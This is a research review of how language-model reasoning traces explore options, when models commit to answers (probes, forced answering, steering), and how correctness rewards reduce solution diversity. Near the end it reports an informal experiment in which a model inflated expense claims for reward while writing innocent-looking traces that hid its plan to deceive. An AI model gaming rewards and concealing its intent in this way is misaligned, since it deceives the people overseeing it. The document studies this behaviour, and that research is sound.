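| QwQ-32B | 12,504 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 12,931 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,250 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 690 | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 2,649 | 1.0% |

Qwen3-32B produced about 1,500 tokens of text labeled "exploration" per problem in thinking mode, compared with about 26 without it. Most of this text came early in the trace, before the long calculations. This is good evidence that traces contain tentative search that direct answers lack. But the label applies to any tentative sentence, so the 1,500 tokens might cover ten ideas or repeated doubts about one.

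In 500 traces from five models, Li and colleagues found that a larger share of text spent exploring was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer. Traces that moved from exploring to monitoring or fresh analysis were more often right, while those that moved straight to verifying or answering were more often wrong. The study did not include problem difficulty as a predictor, and hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more errors.

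### Stated plans and actual choices

Most mathematics problems have one right answer, so a model has little reason to pursue several. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks that call for exploration. In one, the model chooses a base, a ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), a solvent, a concentration and a temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposes five of the 1,728 possible combinations and then sees their results, taken from published data. The other six datasets cover proteins, catalysts and similar problems.

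A language model extracted the hypotheses from each trace, about seven on average. Around 45% of the hypotheses were for choosing options that already looked good, 40% were for trying something uncertain and 15% were against an option. Exploration came up in 92% of traces.

The models largely acted on what they wrote, choosing roughly 85% of the values that the first kind of hypothesis supported, 75% of those that exploratory hypotheses supported and 15% of those they had advised against. Akke and colleagues also report that 94% of exploratory hypotheses named at least one value that the model then chose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five experiments can easily include all three available temperatures.

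When the models acted on these hypotheses, they proposed experiments close to those they had already tried. Akke and colleagues measured this distance by counting how many components of each proposed experiment differed from the nearest earlier one. The distance did not correlate with how strongly the trace expressed an intention to explore. The models also stayed closer to earlier experiments than a statistical method that always picks the option with the best predicted result, and they stayed closer still with reasoning switched on. Instructing them to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not change any of the measures of exploration.

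Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but fail to identify informative experiments because they rely too heavily on the results in the prompt. To test this, they hid those results and gave the models access to the data only through a statistical tool. The models' choices then became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration with known rewards. The tool itself may explain some of this change, since the models had little other information to use.

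The best ligand for the reaction was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 mentioned it in only 23% of rounds, compared with 97% for the well-known X-Phos, and chose it only 41% of the time when it did mention it, so both factors in g × s were low. Qwen3.5 chose the ligand even less often after naming it, at 24%, while the other three models did so 64% to 95% of the time. GPT-5.4's knowledge of chemistry had steered it away from the best ligand. When Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels, the share of its experiments that used that ligand rose from 5.6% to 48.5%.

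### Searches that stop early

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, tested whether models can find every valid option. Each of their puzzles has several solutions, and a program lists them all. In one puzzle, the model sees from above which squares of a grid hold blocks and proposes stacks that would look that way. It makes as many proposals as there are valid solutions, with its earlier proposals in the prompt. The recovery rate is

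recovery = (number of distinct valid proposals) / (number of valid solutions)

When there were 27 valid solutions, GPT-5 found 99% of them. When there were 125, it found 75%. Every proposal was valid, so it missed the rest because it repeated earlier ones. Picking at random from the full list 125 times, with repeats allowed, would find about 63%, so GPT-5 did only moderately better than a method that doesn't track its earlier picks.

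The models did worse on puzzles about logical formulas. GPT-5 recovered 48% of the valid formulas in the hardest version, and none of the seven models found any that used four or five operations. Grok-4 did find 17% of these complex formulas when Chen, Lin and colleagues asked for formulas of each level of complexity in turn, but the same request cut DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery from 26% to 6%.

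These scores measure final answers, but Chen, Lin and colleagues also read traces for one puzzle with 40 valid formulas. All three models started with the simplest formulas and stopped before finding most of the complex ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. GPT-4o wrote that it had covered all the possibilities, while the other two treated their lists as sufficient. A trace that looks systematic may therefore miss many options because the model stops early, though one puzzle can't show how common this is.

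### Abandoned branches

A model can also search badly by switching away from a promising approach before exploring it properly, which researchers call underthinking. Feng and colleagues measured the fraction of steps in each trace that belonged to abandoned branches.

One study collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models on mathematics and science questions. It compared traces only within the same question, so differences in difficulty could not distort the result. In all ten models, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were correct less often. Sampling 64 traces and picking the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about 5 to 13 percentage points compared with picking one at random.

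This correlation could appear even if exploring did no harm. A model that happens to start with a good approach succeeds with few abandoned steps, while one that starts badly abandons many and may never recover. Feng and colleagues therefore edited 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer. They cut each trace at an abandoned branch and had the model continue eight times from three versions of the text, with the branch kept, removed, or replaced by a short summary. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

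| Model and branch | With the branch | Without it | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that abandoned work biases what follows, even after the model has turned back. But removing the branch also restarts a failed trace from an earlier point, which could help by itself. For the first branch in GPT-OSS 120B, adding a summary of the failed idea removed most of the gain, so the idea itself seems to have misled the model. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the summary made little difference, which fits either explanation.

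The experiment doesn't measure underthinking directly, because Feng and colleagues never had the models finish their abandoned branches. It also leaves out traces that ended in a correct answer, where a failed attempt may have given the model useful information.

### "Wait", "alternatively" and other signs of doubt

Changes of direction in a trace often begin with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to begin a new paragraph with each word. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probability of "Wait" averaged 26% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15% in those that ended in a right one. For "Alternatively", the figures were 9% and 4%. The words may not cause the errors, because difficult problems probably produce more of both.

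The same word can also serve different purposes within a trace. Hwang and colleagues found that "wait" tends to introduce a rethink before the right answer suddenly becomes likely, but after that point it more often introduces another check of an answer the model has already reached. Counting every "wait" as an alternative would therefore overstate how much the model explores.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, argue that the important thing is the statement of doubt, whichever words express it. They call this epistemic verbalization. "Wait" is the usual marker in the traces they studied, and *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports largely the same markers in four model families. Regularly expressing doubt can lead a model to check for errors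 that it would miss if it reacted only to visible contradictions.

In four reasoning models, an average of only 24% of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt came when the reasoning path was actually wrong. Kim and colleagues reply that doubt that is often mistaken is better than no doubt at all. To test this, they took wrong traces from two Qwen3 base models, cut them at various points and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the traces then reached the right answer. Without the phrase, almost none of the traces cut 90% of the way through did.

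The models could evidently find some of their own errors once the text expressed doubt. But every trace in the experiment was wrong, so the doubt was always justified. Adding doubt whether or not there is a mistake can do harm, as it did when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule.

### Single tokens that redirect a trace

The blog post *Reasoning modes* reports that changing only the first token of a trace can greatly affect its length, its accuracy and how often the model backtracks. By default, the models backtracked too much on factual questions and too little on arithmetic with altered rules. The post suggests that models learn to choose between direct solutions and long, self-correcting ones from superficial cues, such as the opening word, because training data mixes the two but rarely explains why a solution takes one form or the other.

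A small experiment in the post tests this kind of fork on its own. Each problem lists equations, such as n = 10, m = n + 12 and l = n + 19, and asks for the value of a later variable, x. After finding n, the model can compute m or l next, but only l leads to x. Models trained on solutions in this forward order became very confident at the fork, even when they chose the wrong branch, and their pass@k fell. Solutions that work backwards from x have no fork, and reinforcement learning on them did not cause the same drop.

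The researchers recovered much of the lost coverage, measured by pass@k at large k, by varying the first token among the model's eight most likely choices, with no further training. Changing one token was therefore enough to reach some of the missing solutions, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with borrowed tokens also suggested. This method makes separate traces differ from one another, but each trace may still follow a single path.

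### Options mentioned and options considered

When asked for the capital of Vietnam, one model in the same post wrote that it wasn't sure, ruled out both Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi, and then settled on Hanoi. Someone counting the alternatives in the trace would record two candidates and a change of mind. But the model could probably have answered "Hanoi" immediately, in which case Ho Chi Minh City was never a likely answer.

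A model may also consider options that it doesn't write down. In the biochemical study, 19% of the values that the models chose had no matching hypothesis in the trace, though the model that extracted the hypotheses may have missed some. To produce a token, a transformer uses the internal vectors it computed for earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves, and these vectors can carry information that the words don't express. Kim and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that unwritten doubt can't affect later text, on the grounds that each new token depends only on the tokens before it. Finding out whether a model was really considering an option requires reading its internal vectors, or interrupting the trace and asking for an answer.

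## Measurements of when a model settles on its answer

An alternative in a trace could have become the answer only if it came before the commitment point, after which the answer no longer changes. The text may not show where this point is, so researchers have looked for it in other ways.

### Probes, forced answering and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, or activations, and predicts something about its behaviour. To build one, researchers run the model on many questions, save its activations at chosen points in each trace, and label each trace with the answer the model eventually gave. They train the probe on some of the questions and test it on the rest. A linear probe takes the activation h at a single token, multiplies it by learned weights w, and converts the result into a probability:

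P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

An attention probe first takes a weighted average of the activations at many tokens, so it can find information stored anywhere in the text so far.

When a probe succeeds, the activations contain information that predicts the answer. But the model may not be using that information, and the information may not reflect a decision. For example, a model can't call a software tool if the prompt lists none, so a probe could predict the model's behaviour just by detecting the empty list. A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the information may be in activations the probe wasn't given or in a form it can't decode.

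In forced answering, researchers cut a reasoning trace short and make the model answer. Doing this with an empty trace measures the model's immediate answer distribution, and doing it after every sentence gives a sequence of answers. Each answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, but further reasoning might still change it. The interruption also pushes the model to name an answer when it might otherwise have kept reasoning.

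Steering changes the activations to see whether behaviour changes too. Researchers compute the average activation before each of two behaviours, μ₁ and μ₀, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

h′ = h + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

If steering the model along a direction changes its behaviour and a similar push in an unrelated direction does not, the first direction has a causal effect, which neither of the other methods can show. But a strong push may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so steering doesn't prove that the model normally decides this way or at that moment.

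### Early answers on easy questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used attention probes and forced answering on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and predict the final answer from the text alone. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and the harder ones from GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA.

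On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer accurately from the start of the trace, well before the text indicated it. Averaged over all positions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels scored 28%, about chance, which suggests the real probe was reading information from the model and not solving the questions itself. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

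Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model's answer is internally clear but the text continues as if the question were still open. They measured this by the difference in how the probe and the text reader improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on MMLU-Redux and 0.01 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.44 and 0.23. Part of the difference between the probe and the text reader arises because the text reader was told to withhold a prediction until the trace clearly leaned towards one option. A model can also strongly favour one option and still check the others.

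Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces differ in whether the probe's favoured answer changed during reasoning. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90% throughout. When asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, the model's text identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer.

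Forced answering shows a similar benefit from reasoning on hard questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* reports results for five open models forced to answer at every tenth of a trace. On GPQA Diamond, their accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% with no trace and from 49% to 73% with the full trace. Accuracy rose most steeply in the last 40% of the trace.

The same study replaced the traces with other text of equal length to find out what caused the improvement. Across GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, accuracy changed as follows:

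| Text in place of reasoning | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18 to +33 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +11 |
| A trace from another question | −18 to +3 |
| Random tokens | −4 to +4 |

The gain therefore came mostly from the trace's content about the question. But reasoning also changed 7% to 11% of GPQA Diamond answers from right to wrong. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, so a model's rising confidence is a poor sign that its answer is right.

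### How often the answer changes, and where

Averages across tasks can make models seem to settle on an answer earlier than they do on difficult problems. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of requests and wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. The table gives the share of requests in which the answer changed, after smoothing to ignore brief flips.

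| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Writing a search query | 37.0% | 2.7% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 76.5% | 85.4% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Reasoning hardly ever changed the choice of tool, but it usually changed the answer to a mathematics problem. Answers changed more often on three harder tests, including problems from AIME 2026. Even on those tests, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the last change.

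Those later tokens may still have been useful. Datta and colleagues identify the last change by looking back from the end of the trace. Suppose a model has the right answer halfway through 90% of its traces and corrects the other 10% in the second half. The second half looks redundant in nine traces out of ten, even though the model needs it to avoid errors in the tenth. The same problem applies to Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections confirm the first answer.

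Scalena and colleagues looked more closely at problems where reasoning helped, keeping only traces where the model's immediate answer was wrong and reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. In each trace, they located the sentence that produced the largest rise in the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH500, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer tended to emerge suddenly. After that sentence, the forced answer almost always matched the final one.

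The position of this sentence depended more on the model than on the task. It came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's traces and 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's. Although Gemma 4 committed early, it still did so after some reasoning, on problems it had answered wrongly without reasoning.

To test whether the text after the key sentence mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after that sentence, and 72% of the time when they changed half of them. When they instead cut the trace at the key sentence and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer only 61% of the time. The later text usually had little effect on the answer, but it could change the answer when it contained enough errors.

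### Decisions detectable before the first reasoning token

The strongest evidence that models commit before reasoning comes from choices between two actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call a tool or reply without one. They trained linear probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

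Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, a measure known as AUROC. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered. In more than 80% of cases, the decision that the probe detected at the start matched the one it detected at the end.

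Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from calling a tool. They report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The table gives the flip rates in thinking mode at the strongest setting, each based on 100 requests.

| Model and test | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
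| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering in an unrelated direction flipped none, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the activations.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. After steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning traces had changed. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and in 53 of those the trace contained invented facts or assumptions that supported the call. Steering away from a call more often produced long hesitation.

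These results show that a model can write a plausible argument for a choice imposed by steering its activations, but not that the model had finished choosing before it began reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering direction from activations before the first reasoning token, but they applied it throughout the trace. With thinking mode off, the same steering flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. If the trace only explained a finished decision, turning it off should have made little difference. Either the written reasoning amplified the effect of the steering, or a longer output gave the steering more tokens to affect.

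Deciding whether to refuse a dangerous request is a similar choice between two actions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. A linear probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning trace predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Knowing which token it was barely helped predict refusal, so the signal was in the activation.

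Ri and colleagues also generated 32 responses to each prompt with thinking mode on and 32 with it off. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and type of prompt. Where it changed, thinking mode made the models more or less cautious, but none became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied more often with both kinds of request, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

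The result is limited evidence about exploration because many of these prompts may have an obvious answer, and a model that refuses the same prompts in both modes may have no reason to reconsider. Datta and colleagues' near-zero rate of change for tool selection is consistent with this explanation. Neither finding predicts what happens when a model has to construct an answer in several steps.

### Backtracking and changes of answer

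Backtracking or self-questioning in a trace could reflect a real change in the model's answer or a habit of writing that way. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux. These traces contained 0.020 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces.

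Boppana and colleagues' counts suggest that such moments are about twice as common when the model is less confident. This is weaker than their claim that the moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. The timing of the moments also didn't reliably match the shifts. The researchers checked whether a moment fell within ten steps of a 20-point shift in confidence. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA Diamond, and the pattern changed with the model and the length of the window.

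Ri and colleagues tested individual changes of direction more directly. They found points where a trace switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and generated 100 final responses from the text before and after each switch. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained one. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the responses, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it nearly always moved the responses towards the option the text now favoured. Counting switches in a trace therefore greatly overstates how often the decision could still change, at least for refusals.

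### Probes that read the next option

A probe that seems to detect the final answer may instead detect the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon raised this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). Just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If that option is also the final answer, an ordinary probe can't distinguish a decision from preparation for the next word.

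Han and colleagues separated the two by looking at tokens just before a model mentioned an option it later rejected. At these positions, they trained one probe to predict the next option and another to predict the final answer. Their main test used artificial puzzles in which rules single out one of several candidates. The models wrote out their reasoning with thinking mode off, and the analysis included only correct solutions.

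| Model | Next option (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |

The probe detected which option the model was about to write, but almost nothing about its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy at identifying the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and 0.857 one token before.

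To check whether the probe could have missed the answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the activations. The probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength, but the model may have stored the real answer in some other form. The puzzles also require reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance when it had to answer immediately, so an early probe may have found no answer because the model hadn't yet worked one out.

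In an exploratory experiment with puzzles, researchers replaced the model's activation before one option with an activation from before another. The model then mentioned the second option 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the replacement.

Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce Boppana and colleagues' finding that the final answer can be decoded early in the trace. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on MMLU-Redux with thinking mode on. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe recovered the final answer with an accuracy of 0.294. Always guessing the most common letter would have scored 0.267, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. By the end of the trace, accuracy had reached 0.915. Just before the model mentioned an option it would not choose, the probes identified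 that option with an accuracy of 0.794 and the final answer with an accuracy of only 0.303.

This result is weaker than the one from the puzzles because a control failed. When Han and colleagues shuffled the labels for the next option, the probe still scored 0.426 rather than the one third expected by chance, because models tend to discuss options in order. They therefore exclude this experiment from their main claim.

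Their next experiment gave the opposite result. In Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on and MMLU questions, a probe predicted the final answer much better than the next option, with accuracy 0.63 above the baseline compared with 0.23. It could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's answer rather than solving the question.

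### Model size and the reach of the probe

Model size could explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 100 times as many as the model in the failed reproduction. A larger model probably stores more of the facts that an exam question tests in its weights and can answer sooner. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues' average probe accuracy rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for DeepSeek-R1.

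Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Boppana and colleagues tested the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions. Their probe averaged 64% accuracy over the whole trace, which would be hard to reach if accuracy stayed near chance for much of it. Their probe could use all the text so far, while Han and colleagues' could use only the last 64 tokens.

The difference matters because the answer doesn't seem to be in every token's activation. A linear probe that read one token at a time scored only 32% on DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues could also detect the answer while the model was still processing the question, before it had written any reasoning. A probe limited to 64 tokens soon stops covering the question, while a full-length probe always includes it. Han and colleagues used a full-length probe in the Qwen3-8B experiment, where the final answer was easy to read.

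The probe's reach is therefore the most likely explanation, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Han and colleagues excluded about a third of their traces because the model gave no answer within 4,096 tokens, which may have changed the mix of questions. They also tried to compare two models on both the puzzles and MMLU with the same type of probe, but the probes for the next option didn't train properly on the puzzles, so they couldn't tell whether the task or the model caused the reversal.

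### Early commitment and room for search

A model that settles at once on an easy question can still search on a hard one. If its immediate answer is already right, further searching can help little, and a trace that considers other options will seem to have no effect. By contrast, each of the traces selected by Scalena and colleagues ended with much more confidence in a correct answer that the immediate reply had missed. Those traces support the claim that reasoning can reach answers outside the quick response, although the study does not establish how improbable the answers were at the start.

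Many of GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH500, however, went straight from no confident answer to the final one, as a calculation would. In other traces, the model gave one or more confident wrong answers when forced to answer early, with an average probability of 0.69, and later replaced them. Those traces were more than twice as long. Because the model would have given these wrong answers if stopped, they are better evidence of serious candidates than options that only appear in the text.

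Different traces for the same problem often contained the same candidate answers. When Scalena and colleagues compared pairs of traces, the candidates that appeared in both typically made up 71% of all the distinct candidates in the pair. A model may therefore revise its answer several times within a trace while choosing from the same small set, and sampling more traces would add few new candidates.

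Starting on a wrong path may also limit the search. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which a second, usually stronger, model continued a first model's partial trace when the first model's forced answer at that point was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the second model reached the right answer 43% to 68% of the time when given the first 20% of the trace, but only 26% to 50% of the time when given the first 80%. With the longer portion, it also repeated the first model's wrong answer more often. This fits the idea that existing text holds a model to an earlier guess. But questions that the first model still gets wrong after 80% of a trace are probably harder than those it gets wrong after 20%, which would lower the success rate even without such an effect.

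All these studies use tasks with short answers or a few possible actions. To find a commitment point in a story or a research plan, researchers would have to decide when two unfinished versions contain the same idea. Datta and colleagues made a simpler decision of this kind for search queries, counting two as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. With a stricter threshold, the model would appear to change its query more often and settle later.

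## Analyses of what correctness and preference rewards teach

Training rewards partly determine how widely a model searches before settling on an answer. A reward for correct answers credits every method that works, but it tends to favour the method the model already uses most, even when a rarer one is equally reliable.

### Two correct strategies and one reward

Suppose a model uses strategy 1 with probability 0.6 and strategy 2 with probability 0.1, and both always give the right answer. The remaining 0.3 of its attempts are wrong. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward, J, is 0.7.

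The policy gradient is the change in the options' softmax scores that raises J fastest. Raising the score of option i takes probability from all the other options, so it helps only if option i earns more than the average. For an option with probability p_i and reward r_i, the update to the score is

p_i (r_i − J)

| Option | Calculation | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) | +0.18 |
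| Strategy 2 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) | +0.03 |
| Wrong answers | 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) | −0.21 |

Both strategies beat the average by 0.3, but strategy 1 gets six times the increase because the model uses it six times as often. One update of this size raises the use of strategy 1 from 60% to 67.5% and lowers the use of strategy 2 from 10% to 9.7%, even though strategy 2 is never wrong.

If training continues in small steps, the probabilities change as follows:

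| Accuracy | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

If both strategies had grown in proportion, strategy 2 would have ended at about 14%. The loss doesn't matter on this problem, but it could on a similar one that only strategy 2 can solve. If the model chooses strategies at the same rates there, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts uses strategy 2 is 88% before training and about 45% afterwards. Single-attempt accuracy can therefore rise on familiar problems while pass@k falls on others.

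The same rich-get-richer pattern appears in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of similar form, in which a behaviour gains weight in each batch in proportion to how often it appears, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The developers could predict changes during reinforcement learning better from both quantities than from the starting frequency alone, though they were tracking behaviours relevant to alignment, not ways of solving problems.

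The example is also simpler than a real model because it gives each strategy its own score, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Reinforcing strategy 1 could strengthen strategy 2 if they share steps, or weaken it further if they begin with different words.

### Rewards relative to a group

GRPO estimates this kind of update from samples. The advantage, A_i in its formula, measures how each attempt's reward compares with the other rewards in its group. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

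If five attempts in a group of eight succeed by the usual method, one succeeds by a rare method and two fail, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every correct attempt then has the same advantage, 0.58, so the usual method gets five times as much credit in total as the rare one.

GRPO gives a rare method a much larger advantage when it is the only one that works. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce an unusual idea, but only if the idea appears in the sample and leads to a correct answer.

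A group gives no signal when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. The table shows how often this happens for different chances of success on each attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 92.3% |

Correctness rewards reinforce a good approach only when the model also executes it correctly. Suppose the right approach appears in 1% of attempts, and the model executes it correctly in a fifth of those. Only about 1.6% of groups of eight attempts will then contain a success with that approach. In the other groups, an attempt that takes the right approach but makes an arithmetic error earns the same zero as nonsense. If a different method succeeds in the same group, training makes the promising attempt less likely. Partial credit helped Sun and colleagues' model overcome this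 difficulty on the Manufactoria puzzles, but many problems offer no natural way to score an incomplete solution.

### Conditions for diversity decay

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) analyse how training with GRPO, STaR or direct preference optimization (DPO) changes the balance between correct traces. In STaR, a model generates traces and is then trained to imitate those that reach the right answer. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model of people's judgements.

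They conclude that STaR and an idealised version of GRPO amplify whichever correct trace is already more common. DPO pulls the ratio between two correct traces back towards its value in a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. In the example with two strategies, STaR and the idealised GRPO would push the ratio above 6 to 1. DPO would tend to return it to 6 to 1 if the reference model had that ratio.

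The preprint gives a formula for STaR. If two correct traces have probabilities p_a and p_b, and all correct traces together have probability ρ, then

d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) / ρ

The right-hand side is positive whenever trace a is ahead, so that trace's lead keeps growing and the model ends up with a single dominant solution.

The published analysis and the January 2026 preprint agree that GRPO doesn't protect variety, but they give different reasons for the loss. In the preprint, Luyten and van der Schaar concluded that GRPO leaves the ratio between correct traces unchanged on average, and that diversity disappears through chance. A rare solution may be missing from several batches in a row, become less likely and never recover. The published version instead attributes the loss to a systematic push towards the common solution. Larger batches would slow the narrowing if chance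 were the only cause, but they wouldn't prevent it if the push is systematic.

These results hold only when the reward depends on correctness alone, with little or no bonus for entropy. The analysis also treats every complete trace as a separate option, and it doesn't cover all algorithms that use a single numerical reward. The effect was small in Karouzos and colleagues' measurements, where reinforcement learning applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model removed 7% of its diversity.

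Two common safeguards offer limited help. An entropy bonus pulls the probabilities of different traces closer together, but it rewards two wordings of one proof as much as two different proofs, and it preserves some wrong answers. A penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the damage by limiting all change, including useful change. Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding a term that measures similarity between correct solutions, so that training can reward differences between them.

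### Reasoning that nobody grades

Plain RLVR checks only the final answer, so it gives every part of the trace the same credit. If a model follows a dead end for 300 tokens, recovers and answers correctly, training reinforces the dead end along with the steps that worked. If it compares five methods and settles on its first idea, it gets the same reward as if it had stopped at that idea. Exploration therefore increases the expected reward only when it makes a correct final answer more likely.

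Useless reasoning can therefore survive training. Some researchers call it vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that remain after losing their function. Training reinforces a habit that tends to appear in successful attempts, whether or not it helped them succeed. Nothing then removes the habit unless the training includes a length penalty.

In one informal experiment, researchers trained a model to approve or refuse loan applications, with rewards that followed a hidden rule based on a detail such as the applicant's nationality. When they then made the model answer without writing a trace, it still made the right decision most of the time, with a small loss of accuracy. In another informal experiment, a model filed expense claims and earned more reward for larger ones, but lost reward if its trace mentioned a plan to lie. It learned to inflate the claims after writing innocent-looking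 traces, and it kept inflating them when the experimenter deleted the traces.

Both tasks are simple enough for a model to do without writing anything. But on GPQA Diamond, forced answers were much more accurate after a full trace than after none, so those traces were clearly not vestigial. The loan experiment still suggests that a model might need written reasoning to find a successful strategy early in training, then learn to apply the strategy directly. Its quick response would then already contain the answer, and the remaining text would only look like exploration.

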